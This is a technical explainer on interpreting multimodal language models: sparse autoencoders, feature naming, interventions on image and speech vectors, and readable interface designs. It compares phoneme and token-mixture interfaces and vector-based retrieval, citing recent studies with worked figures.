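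A vector of three numbers is enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that a patch showing a green 8 has the vector h = (4, 3, 0.3), and that b is (1, 1, 0). The dictionary contains "printed digit" at (1, 0, 0), "green" at (0, 1, 0) and "dog" at (−1, 0, 0). If the encoder subtracts b and measures how far the rest lies along each direction, the weights are 3, 2 and 0, because the score for "dog" is −3. The approximation is

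$$\hat{h} = (1, 1, 0) + 3\,(1, 0, 0) + 2\,(0, 1, 0) = (4, 3, 0)$$

The autoencoder has correctly found a green printed digit. Its squared error is 0.09, only 0.7 percent of the squared distance between h and b. But if a green 3 has the vector (4, 3, −0.3), the autoencoder gives it the same weights. The two digits differ only in the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The penalty can also produce features that don't correspond to single concepts. If green digits are common in the training data, the dictionary could represent them with one direction, (0.83, 0.55, 0), at a weight of about 3.6. The penalty on that weight is smaller than the penalty on separate weights of 3 and 2. The "printed digit" feature may then stop responding to green digits, so an investigator who searches for it would miss them. Researchers call this absorption. In a related failure called hedging,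 a dictionary with too few entries mixes concepts that often occur together. Larger dictionaries tend to split one concept into several narrower ones.

### Names and random baselines

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs for which it has the largest weights and ask a language model what they have in common. They can then test whether the description predicts which new inputs activate the feature. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, report the result as

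$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where P is the share of predicted activations that occurred and R the share of actual activations that the description predicted. One of their features got a label about the direction in which objects face, with a score of 0.8. If P and R were equal, one in five predicted activations would be wrong, and the label would miss one in five real ones. Labels based on text are even less certain for image vectors, because a feature may respond to something else at an image position.

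Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that approximates vectors well has also found the right directions. They built each 100-number vector by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some of which they used much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were frequent ones, so these autoencoders could miss a rare but important detail.

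In another experiment, autoencoders were trained on real hidden states with either their directions or the patterns that activate them held at or near random values. These autoencoders did almost as well as normally trained ones on four standard tests.

| Test | Normal training | Random constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
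| Targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The near-random version is a weaker control than it sounds. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but it can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at a right angle to that starting point, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The comparison still shows that good scores on these tests don't prove that a dictionary is good, so a developer should train a random baseline alongside the real one.

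### Where image content meets the language model's features

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders made for text to find the depth at which image vectors start to resemble the language model's own features. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B through a linear adapter. Because the language model never changed, the autoencoders already published for it still applied.

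Venhoff and colleagues ran 5,000 image questions through the system and measured the approximation error and the share of active features at the image positions in every layer. For 1,000 examples, they also asked GPT-4o whether the label of any of the three strongest features matched something in the picture. In the early layers, the errors were high, too many features were active and few labels matched. All three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26, and the researchers conclude that image content is misaligned with the language model's features before that.

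This result and the finding by Krojer and colleagues that vectors are readable at the input can both be true. An autoencoder for layer 2 has learned only from text at layer 2, while contextual lookup can match an input vector with words from layer 8 or 16. An image vector that resembles middle-layer text would therefore have a high error in Venhoff's test but still be readable through contextual lookup. A high error in an early layer is thus weak evidence that the content is missing.

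The late convergence also isn't universal. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found it again in two Gemma models, but in Llama-3.1-8B the error stayed high and the labels rarely matched at any depth. The two families have different published autoencoders, so the cause could be the language model or the autoencoder. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that in LLaVA-1.5, pictures and text about the same class share some of their strongest features for most classes examined, but calls this result preliminary.

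### Comparing features before and after training

Fine-tuning a language model after attaching an encoder can change what the model's features mean. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues studied such changes in LLaVA with a simpler dictionary in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. They collected hidden states from captions containing a chosen word, such as "bus", clustered them, and treated each cluster's centre as a concept. They named each concept using the pictures closest to it and the words the output layer assigned to it.

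They then fine-tuned copies of the model on descriptions of places, colours or sentiments and matched each old concept with the closest new one. Some concepts kept most of their words and became more specific. Others had almost no words in common with their closest match. To describe the change, the researchers averaged the movement of the hidden states belonging to each concept,

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m)$$

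where $A_k$ is the set of examples in concept k, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the hidden states of example m before and after fine-tuning. Adding $\Delta_k$ to the old concept recovered most of the new ones. A developer who has fine-tuned a system should therefore check old labels individually, since one may still fit while its neighbour no longer does.

Batra and colleagues compared language models with the grafted systems built from them. They took published autoencoders for three language models and trained them further on the hidden states of LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, which let them compare each feature with its earlier version. They then selected features that became active on image questions and whose directions were among the 25 percent that had changed most. These made up about 5, 20 and 13 percent of all features in the three systems, respectively. The figures don't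 measure how much multimodal training changed the models, because the selection always starts with the 25 percent of directions that changed most, however small the changes.

They trained on the hidden states at text positions, which had stayed closest to the original dictionary, so their features describe what the language model has done with the picture by the time it processes the question, rather than the content of individual adapter vectors.

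To find features for a particular skill, the researchers compared ordinary image questions with questions about spatial relations. They then replaced the spatial questions with neutral ones and discarded features that responded only to the wording, which left about 60 percent of the features. An autoencoder trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE was much less useful, because its ten highest-ranked spatial features were active on every test example and removing them had almost no effect.

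### Turning a reading back into a picture

A reading can also take the form of an image, a video or a sound. The direct method searches for an input x whose adapter vectors match the ones under study:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert g(x) - p \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

Here g is the encoder followed by the adapter, p is the set of saved vectors, and R is a penalty on unnatural inputs. An investigator starts from noise and changes the pixels a little at a time to reduce the total. In related work cited by Krojer and colleagues, Wybitul and colleagues optimised pictures to match a language model's text vectors and obtained recognisable content even at the first layer.

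With a weak penalty, the search often produces abstract patterns. An image generator gives more natural results because it has learned what pictures usually look like, but it also adds details that the vectors don't determine. For example, if an adapter gives a photographed 8 and a photographed 3 identical vectors, the generator would still draw a sharp digit, even though the vectors don't show which digit was photographed.

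*TRANSPORTER* (Stergiou) uses a video generator to illustrate the predictions of models that answer questions about videos. For the word "walk", the generator produced a detailed scene, while direct optimisation produced an abstract shape. On a measure of distance from real videos, TRANSPORTER scored 125 for one model, compared with 1,850 for the best direct method.

The training procedure shows that the visual detail comes from the generator. To learn the change from a red bowling ball to a blue one, Stergiou compares the generator's own predictions for the two captions. The difference between the output probabilities of the model under study determines how strongly to apply that change. If that model represented "blue" in an unusual way, the video would probably still show an ordinary blue ball. A low distance from real videos is therefore not evidence that the video is faithful to the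 model.

To check a generated picture, a developer can repeat the search from different random starts. Details that vary between runs are not fixed by the vectors. The developer can also edit the picture, for example by changing the 8 to a 3, then run both versions through the encoder and adapter and compare the results with the saved vectors. If both versions fit equally well, the picture is not evidence about the digit.

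### From a reading to a prediction

Krojer and colleagues did not study whether what they read in the vectors affects a system's behaviour, and a readable vector may not affect the answer. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found such a case in LLaVA-1.5. For a picture of some apples, the logit lens returned a number at background positions, as if those vectors stored a count. When they replaced the vectors, the system's description stayed the same and the lens still returned the number. They suggest that the language model produced the number during its own processing.

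An intervention tests an interpretation of a vector by changing the vector and observing the model's answer. For example, one could change the vectors for the VizWiz photograph in which LLaVA-1.5 read an 8 as "18".

1. Write down what the reading predicts. If the patches carry an 8 that the language model uses, replacing it with a 3 should change "18" to "13".
2. Edit the photograph to show a 3, run it through the encoder and adapter, and save the new vectors. Put them into the original sequence at the patches that show the digit. Repeat with the surrounding patches included, and finally with all 576 vectors, which is the same as running the edited photograph.
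3. Make a random change of equal size. For each replaced vector $p_i$ with substitute $p_i'$, use
$$p_i^{\mathrm{control}} = p_i + \lVert p_i' - p_i \rVert \, \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$
where r is a random direction. Language models may ignore most random directions, so add a stricter control: change the digit's colour instead of its shape and scale that change to the same size.
4. Ask about things that should stay the same, such as the other digits and the colour of the label.
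5. Repeat the test on a few hundred photographs. Count how often the answer changes to the predicted digit, and subtract the rate for the controls.

To test a feature, the developer changes its weight from $z_j$ to $z_j'$ and uses

$$h' = h + (z_j' - z_j)\, d_j$$

This is safer than inserting a new approximation $\hat{h}$, which would also discard the leftover error. In the green-digit example, that error contained the only difference between an 8 and a 3. The control is a change of equal size along another active feature.

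### Removing the vectors of one object

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether the vectors at an object's position carry the information that a system uses to name and locate it. They used photographs and object outlines from COCO. Because a system can guess an object from its surroundings, they also used an editing model to paint over the object in a copy of each photograph. They kept only cases where all three systems in the study recognised the object in the original but not in the copy, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs.

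The researchers replaced the adapter vectors at the object's patches with one average vector calculated from a different image collection. They then asked the system to list the objects in the picture or give the coordinates of a box around the target. The location score is the success rate averaged over three levels of overlap with the true box. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Vectors replaced | Share of image vectors (%) | Object named (%) | Object located (%) |
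|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.1 | 35.3 |
| The object's | 8 | 19.4 | 5.9 |
| The object's and one ring around them | 14 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| Random | 8 | 56.6 | 35.1 |
| Random | 16 | 56.4 | 33.7 |
| Those with most influence, by a gradient-based estimate | 8 | 44.0 | 15.8 |

The starting scores are well below 100 percent, presumably because the selection used a different question. Replacing the object's vectors lowered naming accuracy by 38.7 percentage points, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen vectors lowered it by 1.5. In InternVL3.5, a newer system, replacing the object's vectors lowered naming accuracy from 83.3 to 33.2 percent, while replacing a random 32 percent of the vectors left it at 82.6 percent. The object's vectors were necessary for most of the correct answers.

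Neo and colleagues had found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5 two years earlier, though the newer study is much stronger evidence. When they replaced an object's vectors and the ring of vectors around them, about 33 in all, the system stopped mentioning 72 percent of the objects it had previously described. Replacing 40 random vectors affected 2 percent. Their data set has 4,318 pictures, but the percentages for this test are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they probably come from only about 40 pictures.

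Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied random vectors from inside an object into the patches around it, and the system's predicted box grew to match. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, shuffling the vectors inside the object left the location score almost unchanged, at 35.3 percent. They conclude that the system finds an object's extent from the region its vectors occupy, and that their order matters little. The evidence is weaker for InternVL3.5, whose score fell from 72.6 to 37.7 percent after the same shuffle.

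### Changing one feature

Removing all of an object's vectors shows where the information is, but not which part of each vector matters. Kravets and colleagues tried to change only the object's identity. They trained an adapter with an extra penalty on text autoencoders' reconstruction error at image positions, so that its vectors would fit the text features. Then, in 100 photographs, they subtracted a feature such as "cat" or added one such as "dog" at the object's patches. A language model judged whether the description changed as intended and whether it introduced anything not in the picture.

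| Encoder and adapter | Removal: clean / with invented details / failed | Replacement: clean / with invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, with penalty | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| DINOv2, without penalty | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| CLIP, with penalty | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| CLIP, without penalty | 13 / 20 / 67 | 16 / 6 / 78 |

With DINOv2 and the penalty, editing the text features changed the language model's output much as their names suggested. The same edits mostly failed with an ordinary adapter, so a developer can't assume that a feature named using text will control image vectors. With CLIP, the penalty did not improve results overall. In another test, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 93 percent of the time with DINOv2 and 20 percent with CLIP. Editing only the object's patches would therefore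 often miss the relevant vectors in a CLIP system.

Batra and colleagues removed a feature by taking out the part of each vector along its direction,

$$y' = y - (y \cdot d)\, d$$

where d has length 1. They did this at every text position and in every layer. For the ten spatial features they report for PaliGemma 2, accuracy on questions about the relevant relation fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy on general image questions fell by 0.1. Removing random features from the same layers lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points. The test questions for each feature came from the examples that activated it most, so the effect on ordinary spatial questions is probably smaller.

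Without the check on general questions, selecting features only by how often they responded to spatial questions would have looked like the better method. Removing the features selected this way reduced spatial accuracy by 15.1 points, but it also reduced accuracy on general questions by 25.9 points, so these features were needed for much more than spatial relations.

The researchers also removed the same ten features from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which had an encoder and adapter but no training on instructions. The average loss was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the finished system. Instruction training seems to have made the features more important, but the researchers had chosen them because they mattered in the finished system, which biases the comparison towards this result.

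### When an important vector seems unimportant

A model's answer may stay the same after a vector is removed because the same information is available elsewhere. InternVL3.5 receives each picture twice, as a small overview and as larger, more detailed sections. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced an object's vectors in the overview, naming accuracy fell by 9.5 points. It fell by 6.6 points when they replaced the vectors in the sections, and by 50.1 when they replaced them in both. A developer who tested only the overview or only the sections could have concluded that the object's vectors hardly mattered.

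The vectors from a single view also overlap in content. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's performance stayed stable when text positions couldn't draw on the 90 percent of image vectors with low scores on the paper's measure of change across layers. Blocking the 10 percent with the highest scores more than halved performance on a text-reading test. The blocked vectors could still pass information to other image positions, so the stable performance doesn't mean that 90 percent of the picture was useless.

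The remedy is to enlarge the intervention in steps, from the patch to its neighbours and then to every copy of the picture. If a large effect appears only when two groups change together, that suggests each can substitute for the other. Later layers can also restore a feature after an investigator removes it, which is why Batra and colleagues applied their removal throughout the language model.

### When the change itself causes the error

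A wrong answer after an intervention does not prove that the vector mattered, because the language model may have received something unlike its training data. A vector of zeros is an obvious example. Neo and colleagues used an average vector to keep the replacement close to normal, but an average can also be unusual. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3 and may not resemble any real patch. In both object studies, replacing randomly chosen vectors with the same average vector did little harm, which reduces this concern.

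Some tests change the input much more. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) gives a language model only one image vector at a time and asks for a description. It treats a high probability for the first word as a sign that the vector contains recognisable information. But an input with a single image vector is far outside what the system normally receives, and the model may give a common word a high probability whatever the vector contains. Repeating the test with an average vector would show how much of that probability comes from the set-up.

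Damage can look like success when the aim is to suppress something. Batra and colleagues removed features linked to unsafe answers and found that, for a minority of these features, removal made the system's output collapse instead of producing a refusal. An automatic count of unsafe answers could score both outcomes as improvements. In one of Kravets and colleagues' examples, removing a cat from a couch eliminated the word "cat" from the system's description, as predicted, but the system described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf instead.

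Restoring information is a better safeguard, because a damaged system can easily give a wrong answer but is unlikely to give a particular right one by accident. Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran 50 photographs with and without the target object. They copied the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention layer) from the run with the object into the run without it, and calculated

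$$MF = \frac{P_{without} - P_{patched}}{P_{without} - P_{with}}$$

where each P measures how unexpected the correct answer was to the model. A value of 1 means that this head's output alone restored the answer, and 0 means that it made no difference. Only a few heads had high values, mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5. Many values were negative, especially in InternVL3.5, which suggests that the copied output conflicted with the rest of the picture. Even vectors from a real photograph can therefore be unnatural in a new setting.

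For the VizWiz photograph, this is a reason to swap the digit rather than remove it. A damaged system could answer with almost any number, but it would be unlikely to answer "13".

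## Choosing an interface that people can read

Lenses, probes and interventions all examine a trained adapter. A developer still designing a system can choose what passes between the specialist encoder and the language model, and some choices leave less to decode afterwards. The table lists five interfaces, starting with the one that lets a person read the most.

| Interface | What a person can inspect | What it loses | What it costs |
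|---|---|---|---|
| Text, such as a transcript, caption or report | The exact words the language model receives | Whatever the text leaves out, such as tone of voice or layout | A second model to write the text, which makes its own mistakes |
| Phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) | The sounds in order, for someone who knows the notation | Tone, emotion, background noise and spelling | Pronunciations for the training text, and training in turning sounds into words |
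| Mixtures of token embeddings | A list of tokens and their weights | Anything that no mixture can express | Often some retraining of the language model |
| Vectors trained to lie near token embeddings | The nearest tokens, as an approximation | Content that has no words in the training text | Text that matches every training example |
| Free vectors | Nothing without further tools | The least, in principle | All the work of interpreting them later |

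This order reflects what each design shows a reader. The language model may still use the items shown in a way that no reader would guess, as happens with at least one of the mixtures.

### Text and phonemes

With a text interface, a speech recogniser writes a transcript or an image model writes a caption, and an ordinary language model reads the text. Anyone can compare the transcript with the recording, and the language model needs no retraining. But a transcript can't convey the pain in a patient's voice unless someone adds a label for it.

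When a task depends only on what was said, text can work about as well as vectors. *SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) tested the language model EuroLLM-9B on three sets of questions about spoken passages. The model answered 89.2, 79.8 and 73.5 percent correctly when given automatic transcripts, and 87.4, 83.2 and 68.1 percent when given vectors from an adapter trained on such questions. Four language models, including EuroLLM-9B itself, judged the answers. The transcript system had no training on the task, but its speech recogniser had been trained on far more speech than the adapter had.

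A transcript also gives only one spelling of each word, so it doesn't show the language model which words the recogniser had low confidence in. Using phonemes leaves the choice of spelling to the language model. *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared a phoneme interface with a free adapter, using the same encoders and the same language model, Qwen3-1.7B. In the phoneme interface, a classifier assigns a phoneme or a blank to each time step of the encoder's output. Software then merges repeats and drops the blanks, and the language model turns the resulting string into ordinary spelling.

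Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The English columns cover the clean and the harder recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks.

| Encoder | Interface | English, clean (%) | English, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM as published | Free adapter | 3.08 | 7.66 |
| WavLM trained on single phonemes | Free adapter | 3.03 | 7.02 |
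| | Phonemes | 3.37 | 7.56 |
| WavLM trained on groups of phonemes | Free adapter | 2.85 | 6.79 |
| | Phonemes | 2.78 | 6.75 |

The best phoneme version groups common sequences of sounds and keeps the boundaries between words. It matches the free adapter's accuracy, so making the interface readable did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. Training took 5.83 hours on eight processors, compared with 9.25 for the free adapter.

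When trained on only 20 hours of Tatar speech, the phoneme interface had a word error rate of 17.44 percent, compared with 33.58 percent for the free adapter. Li, Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the interface, because both systems used the same frozen encoder. But that encoder had already been trained to recognise phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar. The phoneme interface could use that training directly, while the free adapter had to learn a new mapping from 20 hours of data, so the gap might be smaller with a different encoder.

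A phoneme string also helps locate errors. In the French sentence about the man who died on Tuesday, "mardi" (Tuesday) and "mari" (husband) differ in one consonant. If the string contains the "d" but the transcript has "mari", the language model made the mistake. If the "d" is missing from the string, the encoder or the phoneme classifier probably lost it.

The most accurate version is slightly harder to audit, because the language model doesn't work from a single string. It weighs eight candidates and selects the transcript with the highest total,

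$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{k=1}^{8} p(h_k \mid x)\, p(y \mid h_k)$$

where x is the recording, $h_k$ a candidate phoneme string and y a possible transcript. An auditor would need all eight strings and their probabilities. Restricting the system to one string raised the word error rate from 2.78 to 2.94 percent on clean speech and from 6.75 to 7.19 on the harder recordings. It also made decoding about as fast as with the free adapter.

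The free adapter in the table performed better when its encoder had been trained on phonemes. A developer could keep the phoneme classifier in such a system and display its output next to the answer. The classifier would be a probe, since the language model receives the vectors and may use information that the phonemes omit.

### Building speech vectors out of words

A mixture interface is meant to keep the vectors' capacity while using only the language model's vocabulary. *Is Text All You Need?* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for speech, called Convex Gate. It connects a frozen Whisper encoder to Qwen2.5-7B, whose embedding table has 152,064 entries.

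The adapter averages every four encoder vectors, so each result covers about 80 milliseconds. For each of these frames it calculates a score $z_{t,v}$ for every token v, by comparing a projection of the speech vector with a projection of the token's embedding. It keeps the set $S_t$ of the 16 tokens with the highest scores and outputs

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_{v \in S_t} \alpha_{t,v} E_v, \qquad \alpha_{t,v} = \frac{e^{z_{t,v}}}{\sum_{j \in S_t} e^{z_{t,j}}}$$

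where $E_v$ is the frozen embedding of token v. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of 16 stored embeddings. No further layer changes it before it enters the language model. An investigator can save the 16 tokens and their weights and know exactly what the language model received, with none of the approximation that a lens involves.

The scoring part has only 2.5 million trained parameters, but Hsu and colleagues also trained 705 million parameters in the language model's attention layers, which let the language model adapt to whatever the mixtures came to mean. The training rewarded correct transcripts, emotion labels and answers to spoken questions, but it did not reward choosing tokens that match the spoken words.

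The finished system had word error rates of 3.98 percent on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 8.42 percent on the harder ones. It named the speaker's emotion correctly in 84.3 percent of 2,063 test recordings from eight collections, with accuracy ranging from 64.6 percent on one large collection to 94.7 percent on another. Emotion accuracy may be lower for new voices, because the researchers split each collection by recording, not by speaker.

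Systems whose vectors aren't restricted to mixtures transcribe better. SALMONN's published error rates are 2.1 and 4.9 percent, and Qwen2-Audio's are 1.6 and 3.6 percent. These systems had different training data and language models, so the gap doesn't measure how much the restriction hurts transcription. Hsu and colleagues did not train a matching system without the restriction. The retraining did make the language model worse at following written instructions, with its score on one test falling from 71.4 to 59.3 percent.

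### Whether the listed words can be read

If Convex Gate worked as its design suggests, an 80-millisecond frame from the word "Tuesday" might give "Tuesday" a large weight and a few related words small ones. The weights don't look like this at all. Hsu and colleagues measured how evenly they are spread with the normalised entropy,

$$\frac{-\sum_{v \in S_t} \alpha_{t,v} \log \alpha_{t,v}}{\log 16}$$

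which is 1 when all 16 weights are equal and 0 when one token has all the weight. The averages lay between 0.96 and 0.99 for every version of the system and every task. A token at the top of the list is therefore hardly more important than the one at the bottom. The scores barely favour the 16 tokens over the rest of the vocabulary either. Before the adapter discards the others, the chosen tokens together hold only about 0.025 percent of the total probability, little more than twice what 16 random tokens would have.

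The tokens don't describe the speech. On the emotion recordings, 43 tokens account for half of all selections. The most frequent ones include "CSS", "foundation", "repeat", ".day" and pieces of Chinese words, each of which occurs in nearly every recording. A word for an emotion appears in only 70 of 84,663 frames, or 0.08 percent.

The choice of tokens still reveals the emotion. Hsu and colleagues trained a probe using only how often each of 1,000 common tokens occurred in a recording, without the tokens' weights or order. On speakers not included in its training, the probe identified the emotion in 63.3 percent of recordings. A probe on the averaged Whisper vectors reached 57.6 percent, and always choosing the most common emotion would give 23.7 percent. The researchers conclude that the tokens act as a learned code.

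There is plenty of room for such a code. A single token from this vocabulary can distinguish at most 152,064 cases, or about 17 bits. A set of 16 different tokens can carry up to

$$\log_2 \binom{152064}{16} \approx 231 \text{ bits}$$

even if all the weights are equal, and the system sends a new set every 80 milliseconds.

The researchers then changed parts of the trained system and measured the effect. Error rates can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors.

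| Change | Emotion named correctly (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 4.0 |
| All 16 weights made equal | 81.6 | 5.9 |
| Only the highest-scoring token kept | 55.9 | 337.1 |
| Frames shuffled across the whole recording | 52.3 | 187.5 |
| Recording replaced with silence | 17.2 | 97.7 |
| Each chosen token's embedding exchanged for another token's | 11.8 | 434.2 |

Weighting the tokens equally does little harm, so most of the information is in the choice of tokens and their order. Transcription fails if only the best token is kept, so an investigator can't shorten the list to its first word. If the 16 embeddings had equal length and were at right angles to one another, their average would have a cosine of only 0.25 with each.

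The last row does not show that the words' ordinary meanings matter. The exchange destroys performance even though it keeps every output within the range of possible mixtures. But scrambling a codebook breaks any code, whether or not its entries mean anything. A better test would be to train a second system with random vectors in place of the token embeddings. If it did as well, the vocabulary would be contributing only a set of distinct vectors.

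Convex Gate is therefore completely inspectable but, at least for emotion, not readable. A privacy reviewer might even mistake its token lists for harmless word fragments, although a simple classifier can extract the speaker's emotion from them. To find out whether the lists are more readable for transcription, a developer could count how often a spoken word appears among the tokens of its own frames, and compare that with how often it appears among tokens from an unrelated recording.

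### Other mixtures, and the same idea for images

The training objective probably explains more of this result than the mixture itself does. LegoSLM, an earlier speech system that Hsu and colleagues describe, takes its weights from a recogniser trained on transcripts. That training encourages the weights to favour the words that were spoken, but it doesn't encourage the mixture to carry the speaker's emotion, because no token in a transcript names it.

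*AlignVLM* and *LangBridge*, both from 2025, represent images as mixtures of token embeddings. The adapter turns an image vector into weights over the language model's vocabulary and passes on the weighted sum of the token embeddings. Because the weights refer to words rather than to one model's internal vector space, *LangBridge* was able to move an adapter trained with a small language model to larger ones.

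A developer shouldn't assume that the heaviest words in such a mixture describe the patch, because training on captions and answers rewards any mixture that helps the language model, as it does for an ordinary adapter. The tests from Convex Gate apply directly: measuring how even the weights are, making them equal, and keeping only the top word. The developer should also show the mixtures' word lists to someone who hasn't seen the picture, and score contextual lookup on the same patches. If the lookup gives more relevant words than the mixture's list, the list has little value as a description.

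### Vectors trained to lie near words

Mohapatra and colleagues aimed their adapter at the transcript itself. In the first stage of training, they use only the embedding table of the language model, not the rest of it. The adapter turns a recording into a series of vectors, and training pulls the first towards the embedding of the transcript's first token, the second towards the next, and so on. It pulls the positions left over towards a padding token, which the language model ignores. The loss is

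$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \alpha\, \mathrm{MSE}_{word} + (10 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{MSE}_{pad} - \gamma \cos$$

where the first two terms are squared distances from the target embeddings, and the last rewards a similar direction. The researchers set α to 5 and γ to 100.

An investigator who applies nearest-token lookup to these vectors should get something close to a transcript. The lookup can also show uncertainty. If a recording is equally likely to contain "Tuesday" or "Sunday", the midpoint between the two embeddings minimizes expected squared error, so it helps to read the two or three nearest tokens and their distances.

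A vector can be close to a word without working like that word, as Khashabi and colleagues showed with soft prompts. But this design makes a hidden code less likely for two reasons. The first stage never rewards an answer, so it doesn't train the adapter to encode extra hints for the language model. The language model also never trains on the vectors, so it can't learn a new meaning for them.

EuroLLM could translate from these vectors without further training. On four pairs of European languages, it scored between 73.5 and 76.0 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, compared with 82.5 to 86.0 when it was given correct transcripts. It could evidently use much of the vectors' content as if it were text.

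A second stage of 1,000 steps connects the frozen language model and adjusts the adapter with

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = (1 - \sigma)\, \mathcal{L}_{answer} + \sigma\, \mathcal{L}_{MSE}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{answer}$ scores the output words, $\mathcal{L}_{MSE}$ is the distance part of the first loss, and σ determines how strongly the vectors stay tied to words. The researchers adapted the system to transcription with σ at 0.9 and at 0. On clean speech, the tie raised the word error rate from 2.9 to 3.1 percent with EuroLLM and from 2.9 to 4.9 percent with Llama-3.1-8B.

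The tie also had a practical benefit. When the researchers then asked for translations, the Llama system answered in the requested language 87 percent of the time with the tie and 56.6 percent of the time without it. Without the tie, the system often wrote English instead, as if it had learned only to transcribe.

Versions adapted directly to the task with σ at 0 got the highest translation scores and most of the highest question-answering scores. Nothing keeps the vectors close to words during that adaptation, so a developer who chooses one of these versions should repeat the lookup on the finished adapter. The whole process takes four days on four older processors and about an hour and a half on a newer one.

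### When vectors replace documents

Some developers are moving in the opposite direction by replacing a system's existing text with vectors. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the language model's prompt. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed the passages from two scientific question-answering systems, one on catalytic materials and one on vaccine adjuvants (substances that strengthen the immune response to a vaccine).

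The expert is a small language model trained on several hundred papers in each field and on question-answer pairs. When a question comes in, the expert generates background text. The system compresses the expert's hidden states from four layers and converts them into four vectors. The frozen main model, Qwen3-8B, receives these vectors but not the background text. The expert and its adapter play the same roles as the encoder and adapter in LLaVA.

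The table gives BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles the reference answer in meaning and wording.

| What the main model had | Materials | Adjuvants |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 57.50 | 53.58 |
| Retrieved passages | 61.14 | 60.78 |
| Text written by a small expert | 66.55 | 62.71 |
| No extra input, but training on the question-answer pairs | 67.08 | 63.26 |
| Four vectors from a small expert | 69.11 | 64.28 |

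The vectors improve on retrieved passages by 13 percent for materials and 6 percent for adjuvants. But the retrieval system was the only one of the four methods not trained on the question-answer pairs. Training Qwen3-8B on those pairs, without passages or vectors, produces more than 70 percent of the gain. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what the reference answers look like.

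The row with the expert's text is the most relevant to choosing an interface. That method, BLADE, also uses a small expert but passes on its knowledge in text that anyone can read. It achieves 68 percent of the gain over retrieval for materials and 55 percent for adjuvants. The remaining difference is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by using readable text, since the two experts were also trained differently.

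Li, Xu and colleagues also report that BLADE lowered accuracy on general questions from 42.2 to 34.0 percent, while their own system scored 42.4. Their system has a router that sends general questions to the unmodified main model. A similar router in front of BLADE would probably prevent most of that drop, because BLADE also leaves the main model unchanged.

The vectors need less computation than retrieval. In a test on 128 adjuvant questions, retrieval added an average of 666 tokens to the prompt and needed about twice as many operations per question. The difference in waiting time was small, at 11.8 seconds against 10.6.

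Without the documents, a reader can no longer see why an answer is wrong. In one example, the search for a question about copper nanoparticles returned a passage on a catalyst made of copper and gold. The answer was off the point, but anyone who read the passage could see why. If four vectors carried knowledge about the wrong catalyst, the reader would see only a confident answer. The reader also loses the name of the paper, the conditions of the experiment and the exact wording. And if a paper turns out to be wrong, the owner of a document collection can delete it, whereas the expert would need retraining.

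The system with vectors is particularly weak on exact figures. When one question asked for the average size of some plastic microparticles, the retrieved passage gave 800 nanometres, and the retrieval system copied it correctly. The system with vectors answered 5.6 micrometres, seven times the correct size. Li, Xu and colleagues call this a unit or scale error and suggest correcting numbers afterwards. But a unit error would have kept the digits 8 and 0, and any correction step would have to go back to the document to find the right value.

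The expert's background text for this question gave a third figure, 1.15 micrometres. The researchers display such text only to help interpret the system, and another run might have given a different number because the expert samples its words at random. But an auditor who treated the text as a record of what the main model received would have expected an answer of 1.15.

### Questions that decide the choice

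1. **Can text express everything the decision needs?** It can for the digits in the VizWiz photograph, and for many scientific measurements. The first star encoder's own temperature predictions were only about nine kelvin less accurate than the grafted system's, so a developer could simply print them in the prompt and keep a number that anyone can check.

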